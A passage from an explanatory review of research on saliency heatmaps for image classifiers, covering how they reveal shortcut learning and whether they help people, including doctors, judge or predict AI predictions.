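Heatmaps have nevertheless revealed shortcuts that nobody had planted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while more than 100,000 negative ones came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the label.

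The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source, which suggested that they relied on a shortcut but did not identify it. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections of positive and negative X-rays.

The researchers then tested this explanation by swapping the letters between positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an X-ray received letters in the style of the positive collection and fell when it received the other style. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. The heatmaps had also highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds.

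The drop in performance gave DeGrave and colleagues a reason to look for a shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had earlier found one without such a warning. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, they examined an image classifier that performed well on a widely used collection of photographs. Its heatmaps for horses highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

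The same researchers missed another shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of images to make them square. The researchers discovered this only after a program had grouped heatmaps with similar patterns, and they confirmed it by changing the padding. Grouping heatmaps reduces the number that a person has to check and does not require the person to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but it still depends on the shortcut producing a visible pattern in the heatmaps.

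### What to check besides the heatmap

To conclude that a model is biased, a tester has to show that the suspected feature changes its predictions. The tester has to add, remove or swap the feature without changing the rest of the image, then compare the effect with that of an equally large but irrelevant change. This method also works for blur or colour, which a heatmap may not reveal. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether the feature is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

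The altered images need checking too. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy chest X-rays. In every existing model tested, this also changed the predicted probabilities of other diseases. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one recent model's predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Radiologists found 93% of the altered images realistic, but the images often showed an enlarged heart when the researchers had asked for a different disease. A higher prediction for an enlarged heart could therefore sometimes be correct.

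Testers should also compare accuracy between subgroups with and without the suspected feature. Suppose a model detects a disease only by a hospital tag on the X-ray. The tag appears on the X-rays of 90 of 100 patients with the disease and 10 of 100 patients without the disease.

| Patients | Number | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, tag | 90 | 90 |
| Disease, no tag | 10 | 0 |
| No disease, tag | 10 | 0 |
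| No disease, no tag | 90 | 90 |

The overall accuracy is 90%, but the model is wrong about every patient in the two small groups. The model could be relying on the tags, or patients without a tag could have a milder form of the disease that is harder to detect. Removing the tags and repeating the predictions would show which explanation is right.

Showing that a bias is absent is harder. If the model made no errors among the ten patients with the disease but no tag, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Good accuracy at a new hospital does not rule out a bias either, because a shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex in X-rays from both of their sources, so a model could rely on a difference in infection rates between men and women without detecting any sign of the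 disease.

Both checks require the tester to name a feature first. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent for part of this work. The agent proposes possible biases in a classifier, tests them and revises its list. Its instructions suggest looking at settings, demographic groups, technical conditions such as lighting, and spurious features. This widens the search, but a negative result still applies only to the features the agent or the tester examined.

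## Judging from a heatmap whether a prediction is right

Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whole models. Users more often need to check a single answer. Researchers have used two kinds of task to test whether heatmaps help with this. In a judging task, people decide whether the model's answer is right. In a prediction task, also called forward simulation, they guess the model's answer without seeing it.

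Judging a classifier's answer and predicting it require different responses when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier must choose between "barn" and "flagpole" for a photograph of a barn, and chooses "flagpole". In a judging task, anyone who recognises the barn will correctly reject the answer. In a prediction task, the same person will fail by guessing "barn", because the goal is to match the classifier. Someone who always expects the classifier to agree with them will predict all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. A heatmap can improve this person's score only by making them doubt that the classifier agrees.

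Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments with heatmaps of images. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, than in tasks about the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. People usually benefited in tasks about the AI only when the AI was wrong, and in tasks about the image only when the AI was right. Heatmaps often had no effect or made performance worse.

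In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an early prediction test, heatmaps gave participants a small but statistically significant advantage. They guessed a network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without them.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE* (2022), ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They compared four kinds of explanation:

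- **Grad-CAM** heatmaps for a conventional network.
- **BagNet**, a classifier that adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the image. Its heatmaps show this evidence directly.
- **ProtoPNet**, a classifier that compares parts of the image with small patches from its training images.
- **ProtoTree**, which arranges similar comparisons in a decision tree.

The researchers tested all four on photographs of 200 bird species, and the first two also on everyday photographs from ImageNet. They hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

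In one task, participants saw the explanation of a single prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they thought it was more likely right than wrong.

| Explanation | Photographs | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
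| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Everyday | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Everyday | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Kim and colleagues report that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This figure matches the average of the six conditions, but no single condition produced it.

If half of a model's predictions are right, a convincing Grad-CAM explanation on birds would raise the chance that a prediction is right to only 52%. A convincing explanation from ProtoPNet, which had the largest difference between right and wrong predictions, would raise it to 58%. BagNet's heatmaps show exactly how the classifier reached its scores, but participants still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

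Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Participants who knew little about birds may simply have assumed the computer was usually right.

In another task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also had to pick the class the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

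| Explanation and photographs | Found correct class, model right | Found correct class, model wrong | Found model's choice, model right | Found model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, everyday | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

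Despite the 71.2% for Grad-CAM on birds, participants found the correct class about as often as by guessing when the model was wrong, although they still identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps seem to have shown which class the model favoured, which is the correct class only when the model is right. Users who can see the model's answer already know which class it favoured.

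Participants' confidence in a prediction also had almost no correlation with the overlap scores of its Grad-CAM heatmap. When the researchers told participants what the everyday photographs showed, their accuracy fell slightly in six of eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that the labels may have led people to prefer heatmaps that covered the named object, which was not a good guide to the answer.

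Participants valued the explanations anyway. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Heatmaps beside a confidence score

Users can usually see the predicted label and sometimes the model's confidence. The accept-or-reject test in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* had these conditions and 320 participants. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The researchers had altered the rest, almost imperceptibly, to make it fail. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the classifier was right.

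| What participants saw with the label | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The object map came from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. On everyday photographs, participants did about as well with this map as with the two real explanation methods.

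The heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. In this analysis, people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time on everyday photographs, and heatmaps added roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. The object map produced a similar gain, so the improvement may have come from drawing attention to the object or making people more cautious rather than from information about the classifier.

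When judging dog-breed predictions, people shown a heatmap did worse than an automatic rule that accepted every answer above a fixed confidence (81.1%). Most participants could not tell similar breeds apart, and the heatmaps covered a large part of the dog without showing which feature mattered. The heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the answer was right, so they could look plausible even when it was wrong.

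### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Prediction tasks have given more favourable results. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to guess which of two labels a classifier had given to each of 150 photographs. One of the two labels was always correct, and the classifier was wrong about 100 of the photographs.

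Bayesian teaching is a way of choosing explanations by calculating which ones would lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. The researchers used it to select example photographs of the two classes. They also made heatmaps by hiding parts of each photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the classifier's probability for the class high.

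| What participants saw | Correct guesses, classifier right | Correct guesses, classifier wrong | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Heatmaps and helpful examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the classifier's unusually high share of errors. If the classifier had been wrong about only 10% of the photographs, and participants had responded in the same way, the explanations would have lowered overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. They would have helped overall only if the classifier had been wrong more than about 36% of the time.

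Across all groups, heatmaps raised the odds of a correct guess by about 50% when the classifier was wrong and lowered them by about 43% when it was right. Compared with random examples, the helpful examples significantly improved guesses only when the classifier was right.

Yang and colleagues argue that heatmaps help by reducing "belief projection", people's tendency to expect the classifier to share their own view. Without explanations, participants were especially likely to expect the classifier to label familiar objects correctly. Heatmaps weakened this effect, apparently by showing people that the classifier might use different evidence than they did.

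Heatmaps made participants more doubtful of the classifier's predictions, whether right or wrong. The odds that a participant expected the correct label fell by about 35% when the classifier was wrong and 43% when it was right. Doubt did not increase more for wrong predictions, so the heatmaps did not help participants tell them from right ones. Participants' scores improved mainly because the test contained so many errors.

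### Comparison with where one would look oneself

In a follow-up, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people compare a heatmap with the one they would draw themselves. If the heatmap resembles what they would mark for "barn", they become more confident that the classifier chose "barn". The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) P(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) P(*c*′ | *x*)

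Here *x* is the photograph, *e* is the heatmap and *c* is a possible label, and the sum runs over all the labels on offer. P(*c* | *x*) is the person's expectation before seeing the heatmap. The other term depends on *s*, the similarity between the heatmap and the person's own map for that label, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern):

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp(−*λ*(1 − *s*))

The constant *λ* determines how strongly similarity affects the person's belief. Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier chose "toaster". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to their map for "toaster" and 0.8 to their map for "quill". If *λ* is 4, seeing the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × 0.5), or 7.4, and the probability of "quill" rises from 30% to 76%.

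The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had got wrong. One group guessed the classifier's answers without heatmaps and another guessed with them. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label.

Heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's guesses by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. Unlike in the earlier study, heatmaps increased people's doubts mainly when the classifier was wrong. But they lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs. If the classifier were wrong only 10% of the time, the same effects would lower average accuracy by about 1 point.

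The theory's predictions correlated with people's guesses at 0.86. Some of this agreement arises because the theory starts from the guesses people made without heatmaps. But the predictions were significantly worse when the researchers left out the comparison between maps, so the comparison seems to explain part of how people respond.

If the theory is right, people use a heatmap's plausibility to predict the classifier's output. This works only if a plausible heatmap for one label would look different from a plausible heatmap for the other. The knee scans did not meet this condition, because a heatmap highlighting the meniscus was consistent with either label.

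The theory also helps explain why heatmaps were less useful in the judging tasks. If someone has to guess between "barn" and "flagpole", a heatmap on the flagpole gives away the answer. If the label "flagpole" is already visible, the same heatmap matches what a person would expect for that label, so it makes the wrong answer look reasonable.

### Estimating accuracy from heatmaps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use heatmaps to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a whole class of objects. Their analysis covered 166 people, most of whom had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They estimated the percentage of photographs in the class that the classifier would get right, then guessed which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

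| Heatmap method | Average error of accuracy estimate | Wrong guesses about single photographs | Average feature portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.41 |

Participants made significantly better estimates with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods. When they guessed about single photographs, Grad-CAM's advantage was significant only over LIME. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods, so one could not have used these ratings to identify the most useful method.

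The study had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether any of the methods helped. A wrong-guess rate of 37% is better than tossing a coin, but people could do well without looking at the heatmaps. For example, if the classifier classified 75% of the photographs correctly, someone who always guessed "right" would be wrong only 25% of the time.

Participants did best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics that Kares and colleagues used. These metrics included feature portion, on which Grad-CAM scored lowest, and several measures of faithfulness.

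Within a method, however, estimates tended to be better for classes with a higher feature portion. For each 0.1 increase, the average error was about 1.4 points smaller with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller with Guided Backpropagation. The relationship was not significant for LIME. These results rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates their statistical significance. Object size may again be a confounder.

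Most of the other significant relationships were the opposite of what was expected. With LIME, for example, estimates were worse for heatmaps that scored better on insertion, a faithfulness test that restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image and measures how quickly the class's probability rises.

### When prior beliefs decide the result

People's expectations can also determine which explanation method seems best. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studies belief bias, the tendency to judge a claim by whether it fits one's beliefs rather than by its logic. People with this bias can score well in a prediction task without understanding how the model works, as long as the model is accurate.

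The researchers tested this with models that find answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. One was a good model. They had trained another to follow an absurd rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Participants saw the model's real answer after each guess, so they had a chance to learn the rule.

| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, good model | Correct guesses, absurd rule |
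|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, participants chose the true answer for 48% of the questions in the absurd-rule condition, three times as often as the model's answer. Highlights helped with both models, perhaps partly because they could mark the answer itself. Plain gradients did better than Integrated Gradients when the model departed from people's expectations, but a researcher who tested only the good model would conclude that Integrated Gradients was the better method.

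The researchers also showed 48 people the highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better. With Integrated Gradients, participants picked the good model over the one with the absurd rule 95% of the time. When the alternative was a mediocre model, with an F1 score about 20 points lower, they were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. With plain gradients, they were right 89% of the time when the alternative was the model with the absurd rule and 85% when it was the mediocre model.

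In the harder comparison, about half of participants' comments on Integrated Gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, so participants could not tell from implausible highlights which model was worse. González and colleagues recommend testing explanations on models of varying quality. Another option is to use invented subjects that nobody has prior beliefs about.

### Heatmaps without visual intuition

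Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used artificial data to remove these beliefs almost entirely. Their 200 participants saw curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Each curve was a random walk with a small peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random place. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to spot without help.

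A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the label, but did not show whether that part was a peak or a valley. The researchers varied how correct the explanations were by shifting the heatmap sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant part. Each participant worked with one of these levels, first on 20 practice curves with feedback and then on 20 test curves without it.

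| Overlap with the relevant part | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were significantly less accurate at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and only about half of those could describe the rule. At 70% and 55%, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly.

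The curves separate the correctness of an explanation from its plausibility. With a photograph of a bird, people can see that a heatmap on the sky is odd, or ignore it and recognise the bird anyway. The participants in this experiment did not know where the evidence should lie, and the heatmaps looked broadly the same at every level, so accuracy fell because the heatmaps were misplaced, not because of how plausible they looked.

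Without visual intuition, people were also poor at judging whether an explanation had helped them. At full overlap, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 40% still agreed at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. Self-rated understanding and satisfaction correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Judging plausibility requires some knowledge of what the evidence should look like, and feeling that one understands an explanation is not a reliable substitute for that knowledge.

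The experiment does not show whether people could detect errors, because the simulated AI was always right. Baer and colleagues suggest separately varying whether the AI and the explanation are correct, to test whether people notice the AI's flawed reasoning when a heatmap shows it accurately.

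## Doctors' use of plausible heatmaps

Most participants in these experiments had no special training in the task. Doctors know what the evidence for a diagnosis should look like, so they might make better use of a heatmap's plausibility. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons each to classify the tumours in 25 brain scans as lower-grade or high-grade. The doctors first gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's answer with a heatmap and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

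The classifier was 88.0% accurate. Jin and Fatehi chose SmoothGrad for the heatmaps after comparing the faithfulness of 16 methods. But in the group's computational tests on brain tumours, SmoothGrad had the same median MSFI, 0.39, for right and wrong predictions. Unless the doctors noticed something that MSFI does not measure, they could not have used the plausibility of these heatmaps to tell when the AI was wrong.

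Doctors may also judge heatmaps differently from lay people, who are bothered more when a heatmap misses parts of an object than when it highlights the background. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, an early version of their paper on plausibility, report that neurosurgeons preferred a heatmap that missed part of the relevant area to one that highlighted something outside it, because they struggled to make sense of the extra areas.

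### Ratings and agreement with the AI

Jin, Li and Hamarneh later reanalysed 744 of the neurosurgeons' decisions to test whether plausible heatmaps make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answers.

| Final decision | Number | Mean rating | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 649 | 6.45 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Disagreed with the AI | 95 | 3.82 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

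The difference is statistically significant and fairly large. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen agreement would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen disagreement about 75% of the time. But doctors who found a heatmap unconvincing still usually agreed with the AI. The quartiles imply that more than 160 agreements had a rating of 5 or lower, compared with about 70 disagreements.

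The ratings could differ because some scans are easier than others. If a tumour is obviously high-grade, the doctor and the AI will probably both classify it that way, and the heatmap may also look better. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore controlled for each scan's easiness, measured by the participants' average accuracy on it. They still found that a plausible heatmap increased the probability of agreement, and they interpret this as a causal effect.

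This control does not account for differences between doctors who read the same scan. They all saw the same heatmap, so if one rated it 9 and another rated it 3, the difference came from the doctors. One likely source is the opinion each doctor had formed before seeing the AI's answer. The rating question asked how well the heatmap matched the doctor's own clinical judgment, so a doctor who already agreed with the AI had a reason to give a higher rating.

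This alone could produce a gap like the one in the table. Suppose doctors initially agree with the AI in 80 of 100 cases, keep their answers, and rate those heatmaps 7 on average. They rate the heatmaps in the other 20 cases 4 on average, and in five of these they switch to the AI's answer because they trust the AI regardless of the heatmap. The mean rating is then 6.8 for the 85 final agreements and 4.0 for the 15 disagreements, even though no heatmap changed a decision.

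A stricter analysis would use only the cases in which the doctor's first judgment differed from the AI's, and check whether doctors switched to the AI's answer more often when they rated the heatmap highly. The study recorded first judgments, so the data exist. An experiment could go further by randomly giving some doctors a well-placed heatmap and others a misplaced one for the same scan and AI answer.

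Agreement also differs from acceptance, as Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge. With only two grades to choose from, a doctor who ignores the AI can still give the same grade. If the AI is right 88% of the time and a doctor who ignores it is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 73% of scans (0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20).

Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that this mixing makes their estimate too low. The agreements include some cases in which the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, and if doctors rated those heatmaps as low as the ones in the disagreement group, those ratings would pull down the average for agreements. But a doctor who independently reached the AI's answer probably liked the heatmap more than one who reached a different answer, so the comparison could overstate the effect of plausibility.

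### When acting on plausibility helps

Even if plausible heatmaps make doctors accept more of an AI's answers, this improves their decisions only if they accept the right ones. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *H* the doctor's accuracy without help. The doctor accepts a share *t* of the AI's right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, and decides the remaining cases alone. Assume the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's.

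A final answer can be right in three ways:

- The AI is right and the doctor accepts its answer, with probability *At*.
- The AI is right, the doctor rejects its answer but reaches the right one alone, with probability *HA*(1 − *t*).
- The AI is wrong, the doctor rejects its answer and reaches the right one alone, with probability *H*(1 − *A*)(1 − *f*).

Adding these gives

team accuracy = *At* + *H*[*A*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *f*)]

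Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and the doctor 80%. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, team accuracy is 0.765 + 0.80 × (0.085 + 0.075), or 0.893, which is better than either alone. If the doctor accepts 70% of both, team accuracy is 0.595 + 0.80 × (0.255 + 0.045), or 0.835, which is worse than the 0.85 the doctor would get by accepting every answer.

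The team beats the AI if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce:

*H*(1 − *A*)(1 − *f*) > (1 − *H*)*A*(1 − *t*)

In 1,000 cases, the first doctor corrects 60 of the AI's errors and replaces 17 of its right answers with wrong ones. The second corrects 36 and introduces 51. For the team to beat the doctor too, the AI must correct more of the doctor's errors than it causes:

(1 − *H*)*At* > *H*(1 − *A*)*f*

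The requirements become stricter as the AI improves relative to the doctor. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the first doctor's acceptance rates would produce a team accuracy of 95.1%, only 0.1 percentage points higher than the AI alone.

The theorem by Jin, Li and Hamarneh described earlier covers the case where *t* equals *f*, and they count the neurosurgeon study among the experiments that support it. A second theorem gives the general conditions, which are that acceptance depends on plausibility and that *t* exceeds *f* by enough. More combinations of acceptance rates meet these conditions when the human and the AI have similar accuracy.

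They also simulated such teams. In each trial, the program drew plausibility scores from a bell curve whose mean depended on whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. An S-shaped function turned each score into the probability that the simulated person would accept the AI's answer. If the person rejected it, the program used the person's own answer. Teams outperformed both partners only when their acceptance rates met the theorem's conditions. No team outperformed both partners when the scores were unrelated to correctness.

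The simulation makes the same assumptions as the theorem, so it confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about doctors. Jin, Li and Hamarneh point out that a doctor may add the AI's suggestion to a list of possible diagnoses and give it more or less weight, rather than accept or reject it outright.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because a scan that misleads the AI may be hard for the doctor too. Suppose the first doctor is still right on 80% of scans overall, but on only 50% of those the AI gets wrong. Team accuracy then falls from 0.893 to 0.875, which cuts the gain over the AI's 0.85 by more than 40%.

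The formula also shows how little weakly informative heatmaps can help. In the earlier example with 80 right and 20 wrong predictions, a user who accepted only answers with plausible heatmaps would have a *t* of 0.75 and an *f* of 0.60. With this AI, a doctor who is right 75% of the time alone would reach 81%, one point above the AI's own accuracy, while a doctor who is right 70% of the time would reach 79.6%, slightly below it.

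### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

To find out whether explanations help doctors, researchers have to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did this with 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

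Participants saw 20 cases under each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports and typically described what was visible and what it might mean. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the classifier was always the same.

Three radiologists decided by majority whether each suggestion was right, and 56 of the 80 were. They also rated from 1 to 7 how correctly each explanation presented the evidence for the suggested finding. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this "explanation correctness" from plausibility because it concerns clinical facts rather than how convincing the explanation is. But when an expert rates whether a heatmap highlights relevant findings, that rating is close to a judgment of plausibility.

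*Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025) gives the accuracy for each combination, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between X-rays. "Better" and "worse" explanations are those in the upper and lower halves of the radiologists' ratings. In the column without explanations, the X-rays are grouped by the average rating of the explanations other participants saw for them.

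| AI's suggestion | Explanation | None shown | Heatmap | Text | Heatmap and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Better | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Right | Worse | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Right | All | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong | Better | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Wrong | Worse | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Wrong | All | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |

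Participants seem to have responded to the quality of the heatmaps. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a worse heatmap than with none, which suggests that odd heatmaps helped people reject bad advice. But worse heatmaps lowered accuracy by 5.5 points when the AI was right. Better heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points when the AI was wrong and made little difference when it was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led more participants to agree.

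These effects nearly cancelled out. The AI always suggested that a finding was present, so accuracy is the rate of agreement when the suggestion was right and the rate of disagreement when it was wrong. Without explanations, participants agreed with 73.8% of right suggestions and 47.3% of wrong ones, a difference of 26.5 points. With heatmaps, they agreed with 71.4% and 46.9%, a difference of 24.5 points. As in the neurosurgeon study, agreement is not the same as acceptance, but the heatmaps did not make participants more selective.

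Overall accuracy was 67.0% without explanations and 65.4% with heatmaps, and the four conditions did not differ significantly. Participants would have scored 70% by agreeing with every suggestion. Decisions also took longer with heatmaps, averaging 39.6 seconds compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

Participants who saw only written explanations agreed with 53.6% of wrong suggestions, more than in any other condition, and their agreement depended less on how correct the explanation was. Adding a heatmap reduced agreement with wrong suggestions to 46.3%. The combination did best when right suggestions had better explanations and wrong ones had worse explanations. Accuracy in those cases was 76.5%, compared with 70.2% without explanations, and the gain remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. But doctors cannot select those cases without already knowing whether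 the AI is right.

The radiologists rated explanations of right suggestions much higher than explanations of wrong ones, so explanation quality appears to have been informative. Part of this difference may come from the rating procedure, in which they first decided whether the finding was present and then answered a question whose wording depended on that decision. Someone who has just concluded that a patient has no pneumonia may rate an explanation for pneumonia lower. The ratings therefore contain information that the participants did not have, as do overlap scores that depend on the true label.

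The study also covers only one kind of error, false positives, so the results do not show whether a heatmap can help a doctor notice something the AI has missed. Only 24 suggestions were wrong, so each of the two rows that split them by explanation quality covers about a dozen X-rays.

Participants' preferences were a poor indicator of what helped them. On average, they ranked text first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text. One participant trusted the heatmap AI less because it often highlighted areas outside the lungs when suggesting a lung disease. This scepticism had some value. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated heatmaps as more useful if the radiologists had judged the heatmaps less correct, which supports the idea that implausible heatmaps had helped to reveal the error.

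### Other clinical evidence on reliance

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, describe a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads users to trust wrong advice. Research on skin disease from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Columbia suggests that expertise offers some protection. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the benefits and risks of explanations in that research varied with the user's expertise.

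DHInsights, apparently describing the same research, reports that explanations written by a language model often made participants more confident in their answers, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations frequently raised participants' confidence in the wrong answer, even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations poor. Trained clinicians were much harder to persuade. These were written explanations, so the result may not carry over to heatmaps, which were less persuasive than text in the chest X-ray study.

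A plausible heatmap can also help a doctor accept a correct diagnosis. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared a group that saw only an AI's diagnosis of a genetic syndrome from a photograph of a face with a group that also saw explanations. For one patient, the AI correctly identified Noonan syndrome, and the group with explanations improved more and became more confident. An expert pointed out that the heatmap highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this photograph because the two groups differed strongly on it, so it shows a possible benefit but not how often it occurs.

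The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. One of the 11 varied whether the AI's advice was right, and clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than those who weren't. But the review also links this study and two others to over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

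*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* concludes that the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had the most consistent effects, ahead of explainability and clinical expertise. It also found that researchers measured accuracy much more often than clinicians' agreement with the AI, and that only five studies measured accuracy, agreement and attitudes together. Unless a study reports agreement separately for right and wrong advice, an unchanged average can hide opposite effects, as it did with the chest X-rays.

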